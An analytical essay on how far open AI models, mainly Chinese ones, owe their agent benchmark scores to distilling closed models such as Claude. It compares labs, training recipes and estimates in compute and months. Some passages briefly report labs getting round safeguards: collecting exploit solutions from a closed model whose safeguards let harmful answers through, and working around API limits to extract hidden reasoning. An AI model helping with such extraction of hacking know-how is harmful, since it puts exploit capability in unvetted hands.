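Open models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and people often share such answers as proof of distillation. Copied outputs could cause this, because a model whose SFT data include replies in which the assistant says it is Claude will learn to say so too.

But the answer may really have come from Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same with some customers who used its models through outside coding tools. Someone who asks a hosted Kimi model its name can't tell whether the model has learned to imitate Claude or the service has forwarded the question to Claude.

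Forwarding could also distort benchmark results, because a test of "Kimi" through such a service might measure Claude. Anthropic describes customers' requests but doesn't mention benchmark runs. The risk doesn't apply to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which used the downloaded weights. To check how a model identifies itself, a tester should also run the weights locally, remove any instructions that a coding tool adds (these may tell the model that it is Claude), and ask many times.

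If the model still gives its name as Claude, the name must come from its training, though not necessarily from Claude's API. Many web pages contain conversations in which an assistant gives its name, and a base model trained on them may continue "I am" with the name of a famous chatbot. Developers normally train a model to state its own name, so a wrong name may only mean that they did too little of this training. The name "ChatGPT" is a particularly weak clue because people have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since 2022.

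A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been trained on a closed model's outputs. Its developer can delete every training example that contains "Claude" or "Anthropic", or replace the names, and keep the solutions. Models whose developers filtered the data carefully are therefore less likely to show this sign.

### Testing a model for copied habits

A closed model's style is harder to remove from training data than its name. Researchers can test for that style by training a classifier on text from several known models and then running it on the open model's answers. If the classifier attributes most of the answers to GPT, the open model writes like GPT. But even 99 per cent accuracy at telling GPT's text from Claude's doesn't show how accurately the classifier can detect whether a third model was trained on GPT's outputs. That error rate has to be measured separately, on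 models whose training history is known.

Few such models exist, which limits how small the error rate can be shown to be. Suppose a test correctly flags 95 per cent of models that did train on a closed model's outputs, and that it raises no false alarms on ten models that didn't. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because a test with that rate would pass all ten clean models about 5 per cent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). At a false-alarm rate of 26 per cent, a positive result would raise a 50 per cent suspicion to

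0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.26) = 79 per cent

With no false alarms, the probability would rise to 100%. The ten clean models would also have to be as recent as the suspected model. Older models were trained on web data with less AI-written text, so using them would make the test look more reliable than it is.

Shared reasoning habits are also ambiguous evidence of distillation, because RL can produce them. A model distilled from R1 picked up R1's habit of writing "wait", but R1-Zero had learned the same habit through RL alone. Two models can also make similar tool calls because the task requires them. Most competent agents will search for a method, open the file and run the tests, whoever trained them.

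A closed developer could run a stronger test by putting rare, harmless patterns into its answers to suspected accounts, such as an unusual variable name for a certain kind of problem, and later checking for them in the released model. Finding several of these arbitrary patterns in one model would be very hard to explain by chance. Anthropic describes classifiers that detect suspicious requests, but neither of its disclosures reports such a test on a finished model or gives the classifiers' error rates.

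### Copying through the web and through other open models

Even a perfect test for Claude's habits would not show how a model acquired them. Developers train models on code changes and the discussion around them from public repositories, and by 2026 coding agents had written some of that material. A model could learn from it how Claude fixes a bug even if its developer never sent Claude a request. Microsoft's difficulty in keeping other models' reasoning out of its training data suggests that such text has spread widely.

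An open model can also pick up a closed model's habits indirectly, by training on another open model's outputs. Kimi K2.5 generated early training data for Thinking Machines' Inkling, so if Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's outputs, Inkling could have picked up some of Claude's habits from that data. Anthropic would see Moonshot's requests in its logs, but nothing connecting them with Inkling.

This makes similarities between open models hard to interpret. If GLM and Kimi approach a repair in the same way, both may have learned from Claude, one may have learned from the other, or both may have learned from a DeepSeek model. US developers can also distill Chinese models. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry answered the September advisory by saying that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". NVIDIA's use of GLM-5.2 trajectories is a public example,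 although Z.ai had chosen to release that model.

People other than an open model's developer can also train it on closed-model outputs. In a November 2024 paper described by The Standard, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Traces of o1 in the resulting model would not be evidence of how Alibaba trained the original. The case is unusually well documented because the researchers published it. The paper was one of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records that Reuters reviewed. The review found that distillation had spread from Chinese universities into mainstream industrial use.

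### Why the amount of use doesn't give the size of the effect

The evidence that labs used closed models' outputs is strongest where Anthropic could watch what a lab did with Claude's outputs, as with Z.ai's cleaning and SenseTime's training runs. It is weaker for DeepSeek's R1, because neither the agencies nor OpenAI have published a count of the exchanges behind it. It would now be hard to argue that the leading Chinese labs, as a group, developed their 2026 models without any help from closed ones. A model's style, or the name it uses for itself, adds little support for that conclusion.

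The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a model gained from them. Raoof and colleagues compared teachers using the same number of trajectories from each, and the only closed teacher produced the weakest student. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse. A lab may also send the most requests where it is having the least success.

Z.ai's work on cyber skills is the case so far in which a reported distillation campaign most closely matches a later gain. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges and collected solutions from another American lab's top model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Z.ai had first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because its safeguards interfered. GLM-5.3 then had some success on Anthropic's private exploit test,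 where GLM-5.2 had failed entirely.

The safeguards on some closed models therefore seem to have let through enough harmful answers to make them worth collecting. But we can't tell from the exploit score whether Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to imitate the other model's solutions, had it practise on the same challenges with RL, or did both.

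## Comparisons between developers with more and less use of a rival's model

If training on closed models' outputs helps a lot, labs that did more of it should have come closer to the best closed models. Economists call this a natural experiment because no researcher decided how much each lab used those outputs. But the labs also differ in model size, RL and data, and any of these differences could hide an effect of distillation or be mistaken for one.

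### More exchanges, similar scores

Anthropic's February counts can be compared with the agent scores of each developer's next model. The developers reported these scores themselves, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) collects most of them. SWE-Bench Pro is a software repair test like SWE-bench Verified, but models score much lower on it.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Next model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
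|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | V4 Pro | 80.6% | 55.4% | 67.9% |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 58.6% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not in Microsoft's comparison | | | |

Moonshot's recorded use of the rival's model was more than 20 times DeepSeek's, but the two labs' models score within about 3 points of each other on all three tests, and DeepSeek's leads on two. Without MiniMax, the heaviest user, the comparison covers only two labs.

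Comparing each lab with its own previous model removes some of the lasting differences between labs. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek gained 7.5 points from V3.2 to V4 Pro. Moonshot gained 3.4 from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6, using the K2.5 score that Thinking Machines lists. So DeepSeek improved more, despite having fewer recorded exchanges with Claude. But DeepSeek more than doubled the size of its model and took longer between releases, and Kimi K2.5 may already have benefited from some of Moonshot's exchanges. DeepSeek gives no figure for V4's RL compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it used more RL to make up for less help from Claude.

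The counts may also put the two labs in the wrong order, because they leave out use of GPT and Gemini and because DeepSeek's use of Claude was far higher by July.

The labs most in need of data may also distil the most, which would bias the comparison. Interconnected argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax turned to distillation because, as independent labs, they lacked the usage data that large technology companies have. It also reports that China has no full-fledged industry selling expert-written data to AI labs, and that one team found the local vendors' quality poor. Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. When doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, those patients may still do worse than others even if the treatment works. Similarly, a lab that distils heavily could have average scores even if distillation helped it a great deal.

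The comparison also needs a group of labs that did not distil, and the likeliest candidates no longer qualify. About four months after the February disclosure, Interconnected argued that Anthropic would already have named the big technology companies' labs if it had caught them distilling, but acknowledged that they might be doing so undetected. In September, Anthropic named two of those labs, Alibaba's and Xiaomi's.

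Conclusions from these comparisons can reverse, because a developer that nobody has accused may still have used a rival's model undetected. Anthropic did not name Z.ai in February. When Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out in June, it scored 62.1 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, ahead of both Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an analyst could have cited it as proof that a lab does best without Claude. In September, the US agencies accused Z.ai too.

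### Microsoft's model without a teacher

Microsoft says it trained MAI-Thinking-1, its first in-house reasoning model, without distilling any other developer's model, and it published the technical report in June 2026. Customers can try the model on Microsoft's Foundry service, but the announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), doesn't mention downloadable weights, so this is a closed model. It still shows how far a developer can get without such distillation. The nearest open equivalent is R1-Zero, which learned to reason by RL alone but did not learn to work as an agent.

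According to Microsoft, RL began from a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces. To get the first successes, the researchers prompted it to reason before answering. They first capped answers at 8,000 tokens, then repeatedly doubled the limit until it reached 128,000. The model made 16 attempts at each problem and went on to a full set of 128 only if between 5 and 80 per cent of the 16 succeeded. Microsoft then discarded every problem with a final success rate below 10 or above 80 per cent.

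When a run broke down or a better base model became available, Microsoft fine-tuned the base model on about a million of its model's own successful attempts, then resumed RL. It trained separate specialists for science and mathematics, for agent work, and for helpfulness and safety, then merged them into one model by SFT on the specialists' attempts, much as Z.ai did for GLM-4.5. Both steps are still distillation, but only from Microsoft's own models.

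Microsoft built 265,617 working software environments for the agent specialist from 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. It also generated 130,000 tasks for other tools. DeepSeek-V3.2's RL used about 25,000 software tasks.

Microsoft's finished model scores 73.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 52.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and 46.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. DeepSeek-V3.2, released six months earlier, scores almost the same on the two tests that both developers report, with 73.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 46.4 on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are about 7 points ahead of Microsoft's model on SWE-bench Verified and more than 20 ahead on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft attributes its Terminal-Bench score partly to having no training environments aimed at terminal work.

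Microsoft's six-month lag may partly reflect doing without a rival's outputs, since Microsoft itself says that imitation is the faster way to acquire a skill. But the lag could overstate that effect. Microsoft also used no text from any language model in pretraining, not even from its own models, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba both had models rewrite some of their pretraining data. Inexperience may have slowed it as well. Microsoft's computing power could have the opposite effect, making the lag understate the difference a rival's outputs make. It pretrained on about 8,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips and ran its largest RL job on 4,864 of the newer GB300s, and a lab with less computing power might have fallen further behind.

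The score is still the closest available figure to the agent score of a large model trained by RL without anyone else's examples. To measure the effect of a rival's trajectories, Microsoft would have to train the same base model again with them and compare the scores.

### How Microsoft's claim could be checked

Other models' text could have got into Microsoft's data through web pages and GitHub code. The web pages it collected run to September 2025, eight months after R1 made long reasoning traces freely available. Microsoft excluded Hugging Face and similar sites, where researchers share collections of such traces, and screened web pages with its own detector for AI-written text, but it doesn't give the detector's error rate. The GitHub code runs to June 2025. The filters Microsoft lists for it remove build files and other automatically generated code, but don't include a detector for AI-written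 code.

Microsoft also used other models for narrower jobs. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored the quality of web pages about code. Models that Microsoft doesn't name built the software environments, rewrote vague problem statements and judged some of the answers during RL. Microsoft's claim that it used no distillation would hold even if a rival's model did all these jobs, as long as MAI-Thinking-1 never learned to imitate that model's solutions.

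An auditor with access to the training data could search it for published R1 answers. An auditor with only the base model could give it the opening of a well-known R1 answer and see whether it continues the answer word for word. If it didn't, the data could still contain R1 answers, because a model can learn a style without memorising any text. Microsoft publishes attempts from different points in the RL run, and describes a change from guessing to working problems through. We would expect this change whether RL taught the model to reason or strengthened habits it had partly learned from the web.

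### Inkling and its open teacher

Thinking Machines, the American company that ran the on-policy distillation experiments, made some use of other developers' models in training Inkling. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), it built the model from scratch instead of modifying another company's. But it began post-training with SFT on data from open models, including Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines says this stage took a small fraction of the compute and that most went into RL, with over 30 million attempts. R1-Zero's RL used about 5.3 million.

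Inkling beats Kimi K2.5 on all seven agentic tests in Thinking Machines' comparison. It leads by only 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified (77.6 against 76.8), but by 12.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 10 on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use. A distilled model can become more capable than its teacher if it goes on to learn by RL. Interconnected claims that this can never happen, which may often be true of models trained by imitation alone.

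These leads don't measure what RL added. If Inkling scored 60 per cent on SWE-bench Verified after SFT, RL would have added 17.6 points, even though the lead is only 0.8. Thinking Machines shows only that RL steadily raised a combined score on reasoning tests, and it gives no agent scores from before RL. Its base model may also be stronger than Moonshot's, and its unnamed teacher models may have been better than Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines also ran Inkling on Terminal-Bench in its own scaffold, which could explain some of the lead there.

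Thinking Machines discloses little else about the SFT data. Its *Training Data Documentation* says only that the company generates and uses synthetic data. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the document.

Inkling is a better comparison for Microsoft's model than DeepSeek or Kimi. Inkling and Microsoft's model are similar in size and came out within two months of each other, and each is its American developer's first large reasoning model.

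| | MAI-Thinking-1 | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total and active | 1 trillion, 35 billion | 975 billion, 41 billion |
| Tokens before post-training | 33.55 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Other developers' outputs in SFT | None, according to Microsoft | From open models, including Kimi K2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.5% | 77.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 46.0% (version 2.0) | 63.8% (version 2.1) |

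Inkling leads by 4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about 20 of its 500 tasks, and by 1.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The Terminal-Bench scores come from different versions of the test, but that probably doesn't explain the gap of nearly 18 points, because Kimi K2.6's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores each differ by less than 5 points between the two versions.

The cold start from open models is one possible reason for Inkling's lead, but Inkling also had more pretraining. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

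MAI-Thinking-1: 6 × 35 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7.0 × 10^24 operations

Inkling: 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 11.1 × 10^24 operations

Inkling therefore used about 1.6 times as much compute before post-training. Thinking Machines also trained it in a variety of coding scaffolds, while Microsoft's software training used only a command line and a simple editing tool. Given these other differences, the cold start may account for much less than 4 points. It could also account for more if Microsoft used additional RL to make up for not having one.

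Inkling doesn't show what a developer can do without closed models either, because its teacher, Kimi K2.5, may have passed on skills that Moonshot took from Claude. Inkling may also have gained from Moonshot's own RL, since *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training the model with RL on text and images together.

### Claude Fable 5 came too late for GLM-5.2

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and GLM-5.2 followed about a week later. To distill Fable 5 into GLM-5.2, Z.ai would have had to collect Fable 5's answers, filter them, fine-tune GLM-5.2 on them, repeat the RL that follows and test the result, all within that week. Lambert thinks Fable 5 likely had no impact as a teacher on either GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

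The case is less clear for Kimi K3. It came out in July, three to seven weeks after Fable, and Anthropic recorded heavy use of Claude by Moonshot from May to July. Moonshot could have used Fable for a late round of SFT or to grade some answers. It is much less likely to have built K3's post-training on Fable, because Lambert describes a first SFT set as only the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running RL.

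Z.ai and Moonshot could still have distilled from models older than Fable, but dates can also limit how much those models explain. If Z.ai needed three months to get from its last batch of outside data to a finished GLM-5.2, it would have stopped collecting in mid-March, when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the strongest closed models. On SWE-Bench Pro, GLM-5.2 scores 62.1 per cent, compared with 57.7 for GPT-5.4 and 53.4 for Opus 4.6. A student model can outscore its teacher by imitating only the teacher's successes, but a lead this large suggests that some of the gain came from Z.ai's own work, most plausibly RL.

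The argument depends on the assumption that Z.ai needed three months. If it needed only one, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could have been teachers. The argument also relies on self-reported scores from a public test, and in CAISI's broader tests GLM-5.2 was only about level with GPT-5.2.

### After closed developers hid reasoning and tightened access

A closed developer that hides its model's reasoning or blocks suspicious accounts creates another natural experiment. If open models depend on that reasoning, they should improve more slowly some months later. Lambert says that labs have obtained hidden reasoning by working around the API's intended behaviour, and that training on answers without it would be very hard. He would therefore expect these labs to be hurt if a developer succeeded in hiding it.

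No published study seems to have measured how much hiding a model's reasoning sets back rival developers. In the best-known case, OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning when it released the model in September 2024, yet DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 within months. But DeepSeek could use RL instead, and if the US agencies are right about R1, hiding the reasoning may not have stopped DeepSeek from learning from American models.

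The restrictions of 2026 are an even weaker test, because they don't seem to have cut off access. The traffic continued after Anthropic's accusations in February, and Anthropic counted far more exchanges in the summer. A steady gap over those months can't show that open models would do well without closed ones, and the gap figures would be too coarse for this test anyway.

The remaining evidence is opinion. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the harder problems in RL are building varied environments that a model can't cheat and reducing errors in grading, and a lab has to solve these itself. On this view, cutting off a lab's access to a rival's model would do it little harm. That prediction is hard to test until a cut-off works.

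### How much weight the comparisons can bear

The comparisons make it unlikely that the leading open models owe most of their agent scores directly to closed models' outputs. Microsoft apparently reached 73.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified without such outputs, and Inkling outscored its only named teacher. All the results would fit a moderate effect from distillation, of several points or several months. They would also fit a larger effect on newer or harder tasks, such as terminal work, where Microsoft trails by much more.

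The evidence comes from very few cases. Only two labs can be compared on how much they used a rival's model. The other cases are one model trained without a teacher, one with a declared open teacher, and one closed teacher whose release date rules it out for one student model and makes it unlikely for another. The Microsoft result depends on a claim that no outsider has confirmed. If an audit found many reasoning traces in the Microsoft model's training data, the strongest of these comparisons would lose most of its value.

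## Published estimates of how much distillation contributes

People who follow open models closely disagree about how much distillation helps. Few of them give a number, and many have a stake in the answer. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that "a great degree" of Kimi's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. In May 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, complained that people rarely quantify such views. In July, Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

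### Anthropic's "significant part"

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of Chinese labs "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but it gave no figure. Its logs record what the labs asked Claude, but not how much the labs' models improved as a result.

Anthropic stands to benefit if people believe distillation has a large effect, because it competes with these labs and supports US limits on chip exports to China. In the same post, it complains that people take the labs' progress as evidence that the limits don't work. That evidence is much weaker if the progress comes largely from distilling American models.

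In a later post about what AI might look like in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese labs have come close only because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation. If so, all three were necessary, but that doesn't show how much each contributed. As in the invented example, when several causes are necessary, their separate shares can add up to more than the whole gain.

### Whether closed models teach during RL

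Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (July 2026) that the advantage from distillation has grown over the past year because RL now matters more. He says Chinese labs no longer have to build RL environments from scratch because they can use closed models as teachers, though he doesn't attribute all their success to this. Thompson also wants a law that would stop closed developers from forbidding distillation, at least by American companies, and the case for that law is stronger if distillation helps a lot.

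Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, rejects the argument. He is a post-training lead at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the open Olmo models, according to AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*. In the podcast episode *Open models recap*, he and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, say that using the strongest closed models to grade attempts during RL would be extremely expensive and slow. Lambert adds that these models might grade no better than a model the lab had adapted for the job.

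The expense depends on how much the grader has to read. Suppose an RL run has 30 million attempts, about as many as Inkling's, and each is 50,000 tokens long. At the $5 per million input tokens that Thompson gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reading every finished attempt once would cost

30 million × 50,000 × $5 ÷ 1 million = $7.5 million

If the model instead graded each of 100 steps separately, rereading the history each time, it would read about 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the bill would be $375 million. Both estimates leave out the grader's output and any discount for repeated text. A well-funded lab could pay the smaller bill, and Anthropic attributed five times as many exchanges as that bill covers to Alibaba over three months. Lambert's objection on cost is therefore convincing for step-by-step grading, but less so for a single grade per attempt. Brand also says the grader should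 run on or near the lab's own chips so that training doesn't have to wait for it.

RL could also make distillation more valuable in a way that doesn't depend on the cost of grading. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reported in October 2026 that RL and related techniques use over half of American firms' computing power, up from about 5 per cent in early 2024. A rival can imitate the resulting skills through ordinary SFT, without using a closed model in its own RL. The models distilled from R1 show that this can work for small models, but no one has published a comparable test on a model the size of Kimi K3.

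Thompson's point about environments also has some support, because Anthropic says Alibaba and Xiaomi used Claude to help build theirs. That would save engineering time even if the companies never used Claude to teach or grade the model being trained.

### The cold start and new domains

Lambert has argued since February that distillation matters less than people think. At first he said it wasn't a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. By July, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he thought distillation from closed American models had contributed to that model "at most to a relatively small degree", if at all. In his written reply to Thompson, he said distillation's impact was falling.

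Beren Millidge, who wrote *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also thinks people have exaggerated the importance of distillation. Both he and Lambert have professional reasons to play it down. Lambert builds open models using other models' outputs and opposes new restrictions on the practice, and Millidge says his employer, Zyphra, distils too.

Millidge, Lambert and Brand argue that distilled data mainly supplies the cold start, while RL brings the larger gains. Millidge says RL can build on a weak initial signal in surprisingly few steps. Lambert and Brand point out that if distillation were enough, others could catch up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by training on their outputs, and nobody has done so through SFT alone. But these arguments don't establish how far RL would have got without a distilled start.

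A lab without a rival's data can filter its own model's attempts instead, but only if the model succeeds often enough. Suppose it wants 10,000 successful trajectories of 50,000 tokens each:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 1 billion |
| 12% | 83,000 | 4.2 billion |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 5 trillion |

The middle row uses DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's success rate on a sample of DeepSeek's synthetic tasks, and at that rate the lab hardly needs a teacher. If the success rate were 0.01 per cent, the lab would have to generate 5,000 times as many tokens for each correct solution as a teacher that succeeds half the time. It could start with easier tasks or hire experts instead, but whether RL starts working in a new domain might still depend on access to a rival's solutions.

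Lambert partly agrees. According to Interconnects in February, a lab without a full training pipeline for some skill could get a massive boost by distilling from the leader. On the podcast, Lambert said that a lab could gain "a few months" in a niche where OpenAI or Anthropic is far ahead by using samples from their models. In established areas such as mathematics and coding, he thinks the hard work is writing problems that challenge current models and can't be solved by cheating.

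A lead of a few months in one domain could add up to a lasting advantage if closed labs keep opening new domains. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that wants American developers to have a legal way to learn from closed models, makes a similar point in a passage Thompson quotes, saying that every American advance gives Chinese labs another model to learn from. Sequoia also thinks distillation can account for a small share of a Chinese model's total ability and still explain much of its lead over American open models.

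Estimates of distillation's contribution still rely heavily on guesswork, as the disagreement over Kimi K3 shows. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Moonshot probably distilled largely from Claude Fable, whereas Lambert thinks Fable likely had no impact. Both think distillation explains only a limited part of the result. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little, and he points to the model's 2.8 trillion parameters and to a preliminary score that falls exactly on the trend for Chinese models. But earlier models on that trend may also have benefited from distillation, so the score doesn't show that the effect was small.

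Brand describes a comparison that would help settle how much distillation contributes. A lab would keep its base model and later training the same, and change only whether the SFT data came from the latest Claude or from an older open model. He doubts that anyone will publish the result, because the lab would have to reveal how it got Claude's reasoning.

### Epoch AI's several-fold saving

In April 2026 Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, estimated that distillation lets a lab get close to the frontier across many skills with several times less compute, but probably doesn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It calls this a weak guess. The estimate draws on three kinds of evidence.

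DeepSeek's use of R1 to train Qwen models gave the largest savings. But the savings were so much larger on MATH than on GPQA that Epoch AI doesn't trust either as a measure of general ability. A set of worked solutions can improve the skill it covers far more than the model's other skills.

Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with roughly a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on how much distillation reduced training compute in that case.

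The token count also leaves out most of the computing used to produce the synthetic data. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says the team used millions of GPU hours on the Frontier supercomputer for this, as well as cloud credits. A lab that takes its data from Claude uses less of its own computing because Anthropic's chips generate the data, though total computing may not fall by as much.

Epoch AI also considers OpenAI's mini models, which OpenAI distilled from its larger ones. The mini models probably have several times fewer parameters, judging by their speed, but human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. However, OpenAI can use its larger model's token probabilities and hidden reasoning, which an outside lab normally can't. Epoch AI acknowledges that the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, and votes between two answers are a poor measure of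 how well a model handles a hundred-step repair.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives a more direct measurement for pretraining. The researchers trained small models on 1.7 trillion tokens to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which had been trained on 15 trillion. They estimate that this cost between a tenth and half as much as training comparable small models.

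Training their student with 1.5 billion parameters, for example, took 0.8 × 10^22 operations, a seventh of what SmolLM2-1.7B took. Calculating the teacher's probabilities took another 1.4 × 10^22, though the whole family of students used the same probabilities. If all of those operations are counted toward this one student, SmolLM2-1.7B took about 2.5 times as many. These figures are consistent with distillation reducing computation several-fold, but the researchers tested general multilingual performance and had full access to the teacher.

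### Converting compute into months

To compare a compute saving with the open-closed gap, we have to convert it into time. Effective compute counts an improvement in training methods as if it were extra hardware. If a lab's hardware grows 5-fold in a year and better methods make it three times as productive, its effective compute grows 15-fold. If that growth is steady, a saving is worth

months = 12 × ln(saving) / ln(growth per year)

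A threefold saving is then worth about 8 months at 5-fold growth and about 5 months at 15-fold. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates of what distillation did:

| Saving in compute | Growth of 5x a year | Growth of 10x a year | Growth of 15x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5.2 months | 3.6 months | 3.1 months |
| 3x | 8.2 months | 5.7 months | 4.9 months |
| 4x | 10.3 months | 7.2 months | 6.1 months |
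| 6x | 13.4 months | 9.3 months | 7.9 months |
| 10x | 17.2 months | 12.0 months | 10.2 months |

Open models trail by four months on Epoch AI's general index, and even a threefold saving from distillation is worth more than that. If these figures are taken at face value, open models would be 9 to 12 months behind without the saving.

These figures may not apply to agent skills, because most of the evidence for the saving comes from pretraining or from tests that a model answers in one go. RL still requires the lab to generate millions of attempts of its own. If distillation makes one part of training cheaper and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall saving is

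1 / (share of compute unaffected + share affected / saving on that share)

If RL takes half the compute and distillation cuts only the other half, by a factor of three, total compute falls by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3), or 1.5. That is equivalent to 3 months of growth at 5-fold a year, or 1.8 months at 15-fold a year.

The effect could also be larger than the table suggests. If a rival's examples let a lab skip a long and mostly unsuccessful stretch of RL, the lab would save RL compute too. And more pretraining can't easily make up for some shortages. Microsoft partly blamed its weak Terminal-Bench score on a lack of terminal environments, which a bigger pretraining run would not have supplied.

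### Estimates made directly in months

At least two estimates of distillation's effect in months have appeared since Brundage's complaint. The more detailed one comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy nonprofit (Fist, 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the method. IFP thinks the top American labs have a 16-fold compute advantage over Chinese ones. Based on the past relationship between compute and capabilities, it expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates, partly from the R1 experiments, that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead.

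By the formula above, if 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Recovering half the lead is then equivalent to a fourfold reduction in compute, since 4 × 4 = 16. This is close to Epoch AI's "several-fold", but both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

The figures also leave little for other causes to explain. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, according to Epoch AI. Yet ChinaTalk thinks Chinese labs also gain from following behind in other ways, such as buying training data and RL environments more cheaply once they are a few months old. It also adds two months to the American lead, because American labs often keep their best models internal for months. That would make the lead nine months,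 leaving only four of the 13 months for distillation and all the other shortcuts combined.

The numbers could still fit if Chinese labs have disadvantages other than compute, or if the 13-month figure is too low. ChinaTalk's article argues that America could slow its AI development without losing its lead, and this argument is stronger if Chinese labs depend heavily on American ones.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the current gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. By that estimate, distillation narrows the gap by slightly less than three to six months. The article doesn't explain how he reached the figure, so it may not be independent of IFP's.

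Both estimates concern Chinese AI in general, so the effect on agentic benchmarks could be different. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese labs have borrowed most for coding agents, partly because an agent's tool calls stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. As reported, neither estimate specifies what the labs would use in place of a rival's outputs.

Distillers may now be losing access to the models they learn from. Anthropic says its newest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find workarounds. If Khan and IFP are right, the gap should widen by several months as labs release models trained with less access. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible gap at up to nine months, compared with three to six in September. But that forecast also reflects tighter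 rules on renting American chips abroad, which have reportedly delayed Zhipu's releases, so a wider gap would be weak evidence of how much distillation contributes.

The effect of distillation would be easier to isolate if one lab stopped distilling while its competitors continued, since the chip rules affect them all. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. Press reports differ on whether he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House or thought that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap. However, if Anthropic's defences hold, ByteDance's competitors will have lost much of their access too, leaving a smaller difference between the labs to measure.
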